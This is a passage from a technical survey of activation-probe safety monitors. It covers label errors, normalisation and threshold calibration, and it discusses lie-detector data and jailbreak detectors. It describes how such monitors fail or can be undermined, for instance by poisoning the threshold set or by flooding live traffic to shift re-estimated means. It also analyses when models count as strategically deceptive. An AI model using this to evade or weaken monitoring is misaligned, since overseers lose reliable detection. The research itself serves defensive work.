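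Logistic regression is more sensitive to individual labelling mistakes than a difference of means, because a mislabelled example that clearly belongs to the other class has nearly the maximum influence on the fit. When activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, logistic regression can usually fit every wrong label, and only the penalty on large weights limits this. If the two classes are the same size, a very strong penalty brings the probe's direction close to the difference of means.

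### An experiment with flipped labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested random label errors in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 two-class datasets on subjects ranging from spam to news headlines. They flipped a random share of the training labels, at 11 levels from 0% to 50%, and trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each prompt. They left the test labels intact. With balanced classes, flipping a share f makes a and b both about f, so the factor 1 − a − b falls from 1 to 0 as f rises from 0% to 50%.

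The researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder would make probes more robust to wrong labels, since a small set of meaningful features should leave less room to fit them. They compared logistic regression on the raw activations with logistic regression on 128 of an autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features. Averaged over the datasets, the autoencoder gave no meaningful improvement at any noise level, and the same was true on Llama-3.1-8B. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a later summary by the same researchers, describes a pattern across the whole project in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

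Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of several classifiers in their tests with few examples or unbalanced classes. They did not do this with flipped labels, because the validation labels were wrong too. A developer with noisy labels faces the same problem when choosing a layer or a penalty. Random errors make that choice less reliable, and systematic errors bias it toward the setting that best reproduces them.

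The flipped labels could only shorten the direction, but the errors in CoLA, one of the datasets, are probably less random. CoLA labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One sentence labelled grammatical is "An example of these substances be tobacco", which was among those that a logistic-regression probe most confidently rejected. Kantamneni and colleagues then asked three language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. When CoLA's creators had native speakers check their labels, the speakers disagreed with 13%, so the models may have been wrong about some of the labels they contradicted.

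A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels was about as accurate overall, measured against the majority vote, as the classifiers built on the autoencoder. On the sentences whose labels the vote overturned, the probe was considerably less accurate than those classifiers, and a classifier using a single autoencoder feature was the most accurate. The probe had not memorised the labels of these sentences, because they were held out of training. It may have learned a pattern in the labelling errors, which a classifier with one feature has little capacity to do, or the sentences may have been unusually difficult.

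### Stray formatting in the direction set

Correctly labelled examples can still be flawed. Tehabsim and colleagues found three prompts with formatting artefacts among the malicious reference prompts of MTK, the nearest-neighbour jailbreak detector from the previous section. In Llama-2's activations, these three prompts often lay close to SAA jailbreaks, which append an optimised string of characters. Across 50 random draws of the reference set, the detector's AUROC on SAA tended to rise with the number of these prompts in the draw (rank correlation 0.83).

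To check whether the artefacts caused the rise, the researchers replaced them with ordinary malicious prompts, and the AUROC fell. Replacing ordinary prompts instead had a much smaller effect. The artefacts mainly changed the ranking and did not explain why the detector missed so much of SAA at a 5% FPR. The finding covers only Llama-2. Still, part of the detector's apparent performance on one family of attacks came from formatting artefacts that have nothing to do with harm.

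A linear probe dilutes the effect of such items more. In a difference of means over 800 unsafe examples, three such items contribute about 0.4% of the class mean, so they matter only if their activations are extreme. In a class of 20 examples, they contribute 15%.

Formatting that differs consistently between classes is a bigger problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found that in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from human writing, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Their probes read the last token, where this difference was easiest to use. When they ran the logistic regression on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

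### Measured accuracy on a mislabelled test set

Let A be a probe's true accuracy and ρ the share of test labels that are wrong, and suppose that the probe's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. With two classes, the probe agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = A(1 − ρ) + (1 − A)ρ

For A = 0.95 and ρ = 0.13, the measured accuracy is 0.8265 + 0.0065 = 0.833. A perfect probe would score only 0.87. Differences between probes are also multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, so a true lead of five percentage points is measured as 3.7. A researcher who knows ρ can recover the true accuracy with A = (measured − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

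AUROC behaves in a similar way. If a share a of the test examples labelled unsafe and a share b of those labelled benign are random members of the other class, then

measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b)(AUROC − ½)

Wrong labels distort a measured FPR more, because the true FPR is small. If a share β of the "benign" test prompts are unsafe, the measured rate is (1 − β)FPR + β·TPR. With a true FPR of 1%, a TPR of 80% and β = 2%, the measured FPR is about 2.6%, and more than half of the apparent false alarms are correct detections.

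### Two audits of deception data

Cooney and colleagues examined how many labels are wrong in Harm Pressure, part of a public benchmark for lie detectors. Its questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The dataset labels a reply as a lie if the model gives the answer listed as correct under several harmless phrasings but a different answer under a harmful framing, because the model may be lying to avoid helping with harm.

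Cooney and colleagues first checked WMDP's answer key with a helpful-only model, which does not refuse dangerous questions. The model marked the listed answer as wrong for 20% of the questions, found several correct answers or an ambiguity in 8%, and found no correct answer in 2%. The model may have made mistakes, but the researchers found a similar error rate in their own spot checks. They estimate that about a third of WMDP may be mislabelled.

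Cooney and colleagues then checked the Harm Pressure replies of Llama 3.3 70B. The auditing model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If the auditing model were always right, and every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect lie detector would have a measured balanced accuracy of (0.87 + 0.66)/2 = 0.765 on this data. Neither condition is certain, and the researchers say they do not know how much the errors affected published results.

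The imbalance between the classes may come from guessing. When the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous, a model that matched the key may have guessed, and a guess can easily change with the phrasing. The dataset then labels uncertainty as lying. Because these errors are systematic, a probe trained on these examples could partly learn to detect uncertainty.

The method sometimes produces fewer errors. Another group built its own version of the dataset with a more capable model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The audit marked only one label in that version as clearly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues agreed with the original label in that case. The audit also marked 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

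### When is a false statement a lie?

Correcting an answer key would not establish whether a reply is a lie, because that also depends on what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead now believe the claim, or have learned to produce the sentence without recognizing it as false.

For strategic deception, the label also depends on the model's purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice probably does not meet this definition, since it may only be reacting to a name. Smith et al. compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If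 the dog keeps whining at a clearly sceptical owner, it has probably learned a habit rather than reasoned about the owner's beliefs. The equivalent test for a language model is to change what it believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

Prompts meant to produce deception create two further labeling problems. A model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions within a fiction. A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true, so that a statement contradicting its usual answer is sincere in that context. Such a statement is a lie under von Klinski and colleagues' definition but not under Cooney and colleagues', which requires the model to believe otherwise in the conversation where it makes the claim.

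Using models trained to hide something does not easily solve the labeling problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models with public weights and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. One earlier model, trained to treat its user as female, still treated the user as male in 23% of test cases. The researchers tested their own models on tasks where the secret mattered but was not mentioned, such as translating "I went" into French, where the participle shows the speaker's gender. The version built on Qwen 3.5 behaved as intended in 60% of cases and the one built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because some tasks had acceptable answers that did not use it.

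A model's self-reports are not reliable labels either. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden habits it had never been trained to have, it reported having them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models. Self-report labels that are acceptable for one model may therefore be too noisy for another, and several of the deception studies above used this Llama model.

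### Labels from moderation models and language-model judges

Many datasets are too large for people to label, so developers use a moderation model or a general language model as a judge. Its mistakes tend to be systematic, because it judges every example in the same way. If it labels both the direction set and the test set, the independence assumption behind the accuracy formula fails. Suppose a judge is wrong on 13% of prompts. A probe that copies the judge perfectly, mistakes included, has a measured accuracy of 1.00 but a true accuracy of 0.87. A perfect probe has a measured accuracy of only 0.87, so it scores lower than the copy. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o labels for both training and testing, so it matters that human annotators largely agreed with those labels.

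Judges of harm can be much less accurate. Tehabsim and colleagues manually audited 40 replies to jailbreak prompts, all labeled harmful under HarmBench. Only three met their stricter criterion of actionable harm. Some of the gap arises because the definitions differ, since a reply can be objectionable without helping anyone do damage. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore treat a TPR on these prompts as the share of attacks detected, not the share of harmful answers prevented.

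Automatic labels can also make the opposite error and mark attacks as benign. Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on WildChat, a collection of real conversations that software had labeled "benign". If many of these prompts were attacks, some of the false alarms would be correct detections. Removing the prompts with explicit jailbreak markers barely changed the results, so obvious attacks don't explain the false alarms, though disguised attacks could remain in the data.

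### Harmful prompts in the threshold set

If the prompts used to choose a threshold come from real traffic, they can also include a few harmful ones mislabeled as benign. Suppose there are 1,000 supposedly benign prompts and the allowed false-alarm rate is 1%. In a slight variation on the quantile rule, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the probe flags any prompt that reaches it. In a clean set, the top ten scores all belong to benign prompts.

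If ten of the 1,000 prompts are actually harmful and outscore every benign one, they take the top ten places, and the threshold becomes the lowest of their scores. The probe no longer flags any of the benign prompts, but it also misses every harmful prompt that scores below these ten. If the ten are among the highest-scoring harmful prompts, it misses almost all the others. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that with ten such prompts in a threshold set of 1,000, probes flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% with a clean set.

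More typical harmful prompts do less damage because not all of them reach the top. If they make up a share c of the set and the probe catches a share t of them at the new threshold, the true FPR is

FPR = (α − ct)/(1 − c)

When α and c are both 1% and t is 40%, the true FPR is 0.6%. The threshold is stricter than the developer intended, so the probe misses some unsafe prompts it would otherwise catch. Replacing a low-scoring benign prompt with another low-scoring prompt of either class would not change the threshold.

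### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Comparing a probe's confident predictions with the labels is an easy way to find labeling mistakes. Logistic regression was enough to expose the bad labels in CoLA this way. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that the method finds errors, but they did not show that a probe trained on corrected labels works better on new data. A probe that has learned a systematic error will agree with the wrong labels, so this check is best at finding mistakes that do not follow a pattern.

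A second labeller can find errors that the probe has learned. The majority vote on CoLA and the helpful-only model's audit of WMDP both uncovered problems in established benchmarks. The new labeller was a language model in both cases, and the WMDP estimate is more credible because people checked a sample by hand.

For deception, the simplest filter is to ask each question under a neutral prompt and keep only the questions the model answers correctly. This removes many honest errors from the "lie" class, but the prompt that asks for a lie may still change the model's belief. A stronger filter requires signs of the true belief in the model's written reasoning, though training can teach a model to write reasoning that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

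Filtering by written reasoning also introduces a bias. To confirm that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher must in effect detect the lie another way, so the dataset keeps only lies that at least one method can detect. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why a judge that reads the reasoning did best on their trained models. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for current models but expect them to be insufficient if future models reason less openly.

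Label errors in a threshold set are the easiest to correct, because only the highest scores affect the result. A developer can read the prompts starting with the highest score, remove the harmful ones, and stop after finding as many benign prompts as the budget allows, which is ten in the example above. This procedure follows from the counting argument, not from an experiment. The developer must keep benign prompts that merely look suspicious, because removing them would lower the threshold and cause more false alarms in use.

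## How does normalisation affect a probe's scores on new data?

Even when every label is correct, a probe's scores depend on the statistics used to normalise the activations. These statistics describe the prompts they were computed from. New prompts may include a different share of harmful requests, and their activations may have a different average or spread. This is easy to overlook because a developer can compute the statistics from unlabelled prompts.

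### Three kinds of normalisation

Per-coordinate standardisation is the formula from the first section, z = (x − μ)/σ. Centring subtracts the mean μ but leaves out the division by the standard deviation σ. Whitening rescales the activations along every direction, not only along the coordinate axes, so that they have equal variance in all directions:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

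If the statistics stay fixed, centring alone doesn't change which prompts a difference-of-means probe flags, because it leaves the difference between the class means, δ, unchanged and only alters the offset b. Scaling, however, changes the probe's direction. The table gives the score in terms of the original activation x, omitting constants. V is the diagonal matrix of the variances in Σ.

| Normalisation | Score |
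|---|---|
| Centring | δ·x |
| Per-coordinate standardisation | δ·V⁻¹x |
| Whitening | δ·Σ⁻¹x |

Standardisation divides each coordinate's contribution to the score by its variance, because both the class means and the new activation are divided by the standard deviation. The whitened score uses the tilted direction that Marks and Tegmark use only for data distributed like the training set. Logistic regression could undo any scaling by adjusting its weights, but it penalises the weights on the scaled coordinates, so the scaling still affects which direction it selects.

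### What a small set can estimate

With n examples, the estimated mean of a coordinate has a typical error of σ/√n, which is 0.22 standard deviations for 20 examples. If the values follow a bell curve, the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 16% for 20 examples and 5% for 200. A difference-of-means probe divides by the variance, so the relative error in its weights is about twice as large. Coordinates that occasionally take extreme values need more examples.

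A full covariance matrix is much harder to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and after centring, 20 examples vary in at most 19 directions. The estimated variance in every other direction is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant, called a ridge, to every variance. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses whitening to compare directions, with a covariance matrix estimated from 600 prompts and a ridge of 0.001. In any direction where those prompts do not vary, the estimated variance is just the ridge, so the inverse multiplies that direction by 1,000, a weight set by the choice of ridge rather than by the data.

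Standardisation can cause a milder version of this problem when the normalisation set is too uniform. If one coordinate responds to German text and the normalisation set is entirely in English, the coordinate's standard deviation might be only 0.01. A German prompt that moves the coordinate by 1 then gets a normalised value of 100, and even a weight of 0.05, which might be pure sampling error, adds 5 to the score. A more varied normalisation set would help by increasing the standard deviation. Shire and Kim replace any standard deviation below 10⁻⁸ with 1, which prevents division by zero but would not change a value of 0.01.

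### When whitening helps and when it hurts

Whitening gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot. Whether this helps on new data depends on what those directions represent. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 3 and 1 within each class. If the class means in the direction set differ by (3, 1), the plain direction is (3, 1) and the whitened one is (0.33, 1). In the table, one of the two differences is a confound that disappears in the new data.

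| Difference between classes in the test data | AUROC, plain | AUROC, whitened |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), as in the direction set | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| (0, 1), high-variance coordinate was a confound | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| (3, 0), low-variance coordinate was a confound | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Whitening helps on the new data if the high-variance coordinate was the confound, and hurts if that coordinate carried the intended property. An in-distribution test would favour whitening in both cases. If the class means do not differ along the high-variance coordinate, the probe's direction is the same with or without whitening.

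One developer found all three outcomes in real models using an extreme form of partial whitening, which removes the single direction of greatest within-class variance and then recomputes the difference of means.

| Model and behaviour | Cosine, plain and whitened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 1.00 | no change |
| Llama-3, refusal | at least 0.92 | slightly worse |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 0.54 | wrong effect corrected |
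| Mistral-7B, refusal | 0.12 | direction almost entirely replaced |

The developer judged each direction by deleting it from the model's activations and measuring how often the behaviour occurred. On Gemma-2, deleting the plain direction made refusals 3 percentage points more common, while deleting the whitened one made them 17 points less common. This test measures whether the model uses a direction to produce the behaviour, but a probe can detect the behaviour using a direction that the model does not use. The results show that whitening can greatly change what a direction represents, but not that it makes a probe more accurate on new data. A low cosine between the plain and whitened directions is a reason to test both on another source.

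### Freezing the statistics or estimating them again

The simplest way to normalise new data is to reuse the calibration set's means and standard deviations. A prompt's score then depends only on that prompt, so the monitor can score prompts one at a time. The same statistics can work even when the model changes. Tsatsos applied probes with their original statistics to later models developed from the same base model, and the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

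If the new activations have shifted as a whole, however, frozen statistics leave that shift in the scores. Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation on new data can remove it without labels. The idea comes from image recognition, where AdaBN, a method for adapting a trained network, recomputes the network's internal normalisation statistics on images from the new source. Blurring photographs changes the activations but not the share of each class, whereas the share of harmful requests in a stream of user prompts may be very different from the share in the calibration set.

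Let Δ be the gap between the class means along the probe's direction, and p the share of harmful prompts. The overall mean is then the benign mean plus pΔ. If the developer re-centres on data with another share, every score changes by

(p_old − p_new)Δ

With classes 3 standard deviations apart, moving from a balanced set to traffic with 1% harmful prompts raises every score by (0.5 − 0.01) × 3 = 1.47 standard deviations, even though the model and the individual prompts are unchanged. The ranking stays the same, but if scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts would now flag about 20%.

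Re-estimating the standard deviation adds to the problem. In a balanced set, the gap between the classes raises the standard deviation to √(1 + 0.25 × 9) = 1.80. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts, it is only 1.04, and dividing by this smaller number moves the scores further from the mean. In a real probe, the gap is usually spread over many coordinates, so each coordinate's standard deviation changes less than in this one-dimensional example.

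Shire and Kim observed this effect when they updated the model but kept the probe's weights and threshold. They re-estimated the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the new model and measured the FPR against a target of 1%. Their prompts came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, two public collections of safe and unsafe prompts.

| Prompts used for the new statistics | FPR after re-estimation |
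|---|---|
| Original training prompts, half harmful | 1.0–1.7% |
| Traffic with 1% harmful prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 4.7–9.8% |
| Traffic with 1% harmful prompts, WildGuardMix | 21.9% and 24.4% |

With class-balanced prompts, restandardisation brought the FPR close to its target. With realistic traffic, it was worse than leaving the probe unchanged in eight of the nine cases, and a purely benign reference set gave a similar overshoot. The problem was worse on WildGuardMix than on Aegis. The probes also separated the classes better on WildGuardMix, with an AUROC of about 0.97 before the update, compared with 0.92 on Aegis. This agrees with the formula, in which the error grows with the gap between the classes.

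Re-estimating only the means gave 76% of the class-balanced version's improvement when Shire and Kim pooled the seven model updates tested on Aegis. This share is less certain for individual updates, because in five of the seven the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

If the mean is re-estimated on live traffic, an attacker can raise it by sending many harmful prompts, which lowers every score. In a reference set of 1,000 prompts, detection fell by at least ten percentage points once high-scoring harmful prompts made up 10% of the set on Aegis or 25% on WildGuardMix. This attack needs far more prompts than the ten in 1,000 that are enough to disable a quantile threshold, as described in the previous section, because each prompt has only a small effect on the mean.

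After a model update, the safest option is to run the original normalisation prompts through the new model, because the share of each class stays the same. This does not help when only the traffic has changed, since the same prompts in the same model give the same statistics. A developer also cannot tell from unlabelled traffic alone whether the mean has moved because users discuss new topics or because more of them make harmful requests.

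The formula also supports computing the normalisation statistics from only benign prompts from the start. Re-centring on traffic with 1% harmful prompts would then lower every score by 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 standard deviations. Shire and Kim did not test this design. Their benign-only reference failed because it replaced statistics from a balanced set, so their result is not evidence against using benign prompts from the start.

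### Normalising a test set with its own statistics

Some evaluations normalise each test dataset with its own mean and standard deviation, which can make a probe look better than it is. Each prompt's score then depends on the rest of the test set, including how many of its prompts are harmful, even though the calculation uses no labels.

Suppose benign prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones score 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is midway between the two averages. In a new dataset, a change of topic raises all scores by 4.

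| New dataset | Centred on | Benign flagged | Harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful | calibration set | 99% | 100% |
| Half harmful | its own mean | 7% | 93% |
| 1% harmful | its own mean | 49% | 99.8% |

The probe as built would flag nearly everything from the new source. The second row shows 93% accuracy only because centring the balanced test set put its mean exactly halfway between the classes, where the threshold belongs, so the figure overstates how well the probe transfers. The third row shows that the same procedure would fail on ordinary traffic.

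Centring cannot change the AUROC within one dataset, but it can change the AUROC across datasets that are centred separately and then pooled. For example, HarmBench is entirely harmful and Dolly is entirely benign, so centring each on its own mean gives both an average score of zero and removes most of the difference the probe should detect.

An influential early use of dataset-specific normalisation comes from a method that needs no truth labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find a direction for truth by answering each question both "Yes" and "No". One half of each pair is true and the other false, but the halves also differ in their last word, which is a more obvious difference. They therefore centred the two halves separately:

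x̃⁺ = x⁺ − μ⁺ and x̃⁻ = x⁻ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean of all the "Yes" halves and μ⁻ is the mean of all the "No" halves. Subtracting these means removes the average effect of the word. Contrast-consistent search then looks for a direction that assigns the two halves confident probabilities adding up to 1. Its mean accuracy across five models and ten datasets was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

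This normalisation works best when "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, so Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets. Suppose that, in a balanced dataset, a pair's centred difference along the truth direction is +2 when "Yes" is correct and −2 when "No" is correct, with noise of standard deviation 1. A threshold of zero gives 98% accuracy. If "Yes" were correct for 90% of the questions, these differences would average +1.6. Centring would subtract that average, moving the two values to +0.4 and −3.6, and accuracy would fall to 69%.

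Laurito, Maiya and colleagues note in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that Burns and colleagues also normalised the test set this way. The published accuracies therefore describe how the method performs with a whole balanced batch of questions available, not how well it judges a single new statement. The method also does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one, so a reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

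Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later challenged the assumption that truth is the main difference left after normalisation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), they proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that predicts that feature can satisfy the method's training objective perfectly. They then added "Banana" to half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance, and many instead perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.

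Laurito and colleagues suggest that "Banana" matters, even though it appears in both halves of a pair, because a model may represent combinations of features, such as a positive answer followed by "Banana", which differ between the halves. Centring over the whole dataset subtracts the average of the "Banana" and "Shed" effects, leaving remainders of opposite sign in the two groups.

Their remedy is to group similar pairs automatically and normalise each group separately. The grouping uses the average of each pair's two halves. The truth signal cancels out in this average, so grouping by it does not remove that signal. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on prompts with random words from 0.53 to 0.77, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.94. They did not group the test set, because a new pair may not belong to any group found in training, but they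 did centre it as a whole to match the earlier work.

These failures affect supervised safety probes less, because their labels mark the difference that matters. But the experiments show that normalisation removes only the differences between groups that the developer normalises separately.

### Why raw cosines are unreliable

Normalisation also affects comparisons between probes. Researchers often use the cosine between two directions to judge whether two models, or two datasets, represent a property in the same way. On raw activations, a few coordinates with very large values can dominate the cosine. For example, the directions (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, standardising changes the directions to (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.5.

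Large coordinates also make raw cosines unstable. With 20 examples per class, the difference of means in a coordinate with standard deviation 100 has a sampling error of about 32, which can outweigh real differences of 1 or 2 in other coordinates. Tsatsos compared the safety direction of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with those of later models developed from it, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The raw cosines ranged from 0.63 to 0.99. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gave much more consistent results. Using the base model's standard deviations instead of each model's own changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the chosen layers.

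Cosines can also be misleadingly low. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The plain cosine between probe directions was near zero for most pairs of datasets, even though a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. Nearly all the variance lay in fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. Random differences between two probes' weights in the remaining dimensions lower the cosine but barely affect the scores.

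They therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

This measure explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of training and test datasets, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less surprising. If a probe trained on the new dataset ranks that dataset's examples almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with the first probe's scores will also rank them well. The measure helps explain why a probe transferred, and it is consistent with Checkervarty's finding that nearly perpendicular directions can still transfer. But calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, so it cannot replace a labelled test.

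### Scoring by similarity to fixed examples

A developer can also describe each activation by its similarity to a fixed list of example texts, called anchors, and train the probe on those similarities. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between the activation h(x) and the activation h(aⱼ) of each anchor:

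rⱼ(x) = arccos( h(x)·h(aⱼ) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h(aⱼ)‖) )

With 600 anchors, every prompt becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the width of the model. The main version first joins the activations from all layers into one long vector, so the developer does not have to choose a layer. To move the probe to another model, the developer runs the same anchor texts through that model and leaves the probe's weights unchanged. The angles stay the same if the new model's activations differ from the old model's only by a shared rotation or a constant factor. Because the anchor texts are fixed, the share of harmful prompts in the traffic does not affect the score, whereas it would with re-estimated means.

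Anchored safety probes did almost as well as standard ones on the model they were trained for. Their AUROC was 0.949, against 0.965 for standard probes, on replies to BeaverTails prompts, and 0.875 against 0.886 on ToxicChat. Applied unchanged to another model, the anchored probes reached 0.864 and 0.836, after Bakker and Louizos had used labelled data from the other models to choose which model's probe to transfer. A standard probe cannot be applied to another model whose activations have a different width.

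Transfer was less successful on some tasks. On two-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, the AUROC for predicting the correct answer fell from 0.891 on the original model to 0.725 on others. Transfer sometimes failed even when a new probe could detect the property in the target model. Anchors also don't remove the problem of scale. The angle is computed from a raw cosine, so a few very large coordinates, or the layers with the largest activations, could dominate it.

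## How many benign examples does a threshold need?

Once a developer has fixed the normalisation and the direction, the alarm threshold depends only on the highest few scores in the threshold set. With 100 benign prompts and a target FPR of 1%, it depends on just one or two prompts, and another 100 from the same source could give a quite different threshold. Suppose the set contains no mislabelled harmful prompts and benign traffic comes from the same source, so this sampling error is the only problem.

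### How far the true rate can stray

The developer sorts m benign scores, places the threshold at the r-th highest and flags every prompt that scores above it. The true FPR is the share of all benign traffic above that threshold. It exceeds p exactly when fewer than r of the m examples fall among the highest-scoring share p of benign traffic. Each example falls there with probability p, so if the examples are independent,

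P(FPR > p) = Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, r − 1

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m. These are the tail probabilities of the Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, which has a mean of r/(m + 1). The formula contains nothing about the model, the probe or the shape of the score distribution, so the FPR is just as uncertain for an excellent probe as for a poor one.

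With m = 100 and the threshold at the top score, r is 1 and the formula reduces to (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The FPR averages 1/101, or about 1%. But the chance that it exceeds 3% is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%, so about one in twenty developers who follow this procedure get more than three times the intended rate of false alarms.

The quantile rule from the first section is more lenient. For 100 prompts and a 1% target, it sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which gives an average FPR of 2/101, or about 2%. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav et al., 2026) shows why such differences matter at scale with the example of a phishing filter that screens 50,000 emails a day. The filter sends about 500 legitimate emails to human analysts at an FPR of 1% and about 750 at 1.5%.

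### On average, or with confidence?

Taking r as the whole-number part of α(m + 1) keeps the average FPR at or below the target α. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from the ranks of held-out scores, uses this rule. Bates, Candès and colleagues explain in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that this guarantee may not satisfy someone who has only one dataset, because it holds on average over many developers with different threshold sets. A developer with an unlucky set gets too many false alarms for as long as the threshold stays in place.

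A developer who wants more assurance can choose the largest r for which P(FPR > α) is at most δ. With δ = 5%, at most one in twenty thresholds chosen this way gives an FPR above the target. The table compares the two rules for a 1% target.

| Benign examples | r for a 1% average | 95% range of the true FPR | r for 95% confidence | Average FPR at that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03–3.6% | none | – |
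| 299 | 3 | 0.2–2.4% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5–1.7% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8–1.2% | 84 | 0.84% |

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest roughly 1,000 examples. In their illustration, that many usually keep the error rate between 8% and 12% when the target is 10%. Lower targets need more data because fewer examples lie near the threshold. Matching that relative precision at 1% takes about 11,000 examples. At very low targets, even 10,000 leave a wide range. *FARE* (2026) describes a test for catching providers who secretly swap one image generator for another. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.1%, it gives a 95% range of 0.048% to 0.171%.

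### The smallest usable threshold set

The strictest threshold that a set of benign scores can supply is its highest score. With r = 1, the confidence condition becomes

(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives m log(1 − α) ≤ log δ. Since log(1 − α) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, a target false positive rate of 10% requires 29 benign examples, 5% requires 59, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. For a small target α, the number required is about 3/α.

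If the set is smaller than this, no score in it can serve as a certified threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses 150 images of normal products. That is enough for a 2% target, but at 1%, even using the highest score as the threshold gives only 78% confidence.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a safety monitor that had too few benign examples to set a usable threshold. The probe read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B before each action of a web-browsing agent and predicted whether the agent would fail its task. Its AUROC was 0.874. But Gao had only 23 independent benign examples for the threshold, too few for either of the planned FPR targets of 5% and 10%. By the formula, the lowest target they could support was 12.2%. The monitor therefore abstained, meaning that its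 threshold was infinite and it never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting FPR of zero as a success, since a monitor that is switched off also has no false alarms.

Using only the minimum number of examples usually makes the threshold stricter than the developer intended, so the probe detects less. With 299 examples and a 1% target, the certified threshold has an average FPR of only 0.33%. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves 3 standard deviations apart, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.33% cuts the TPR from 75% to 61%. With 10,000 examples, the average FPR is 0.84%, which corresponds to a TPR of 73%.

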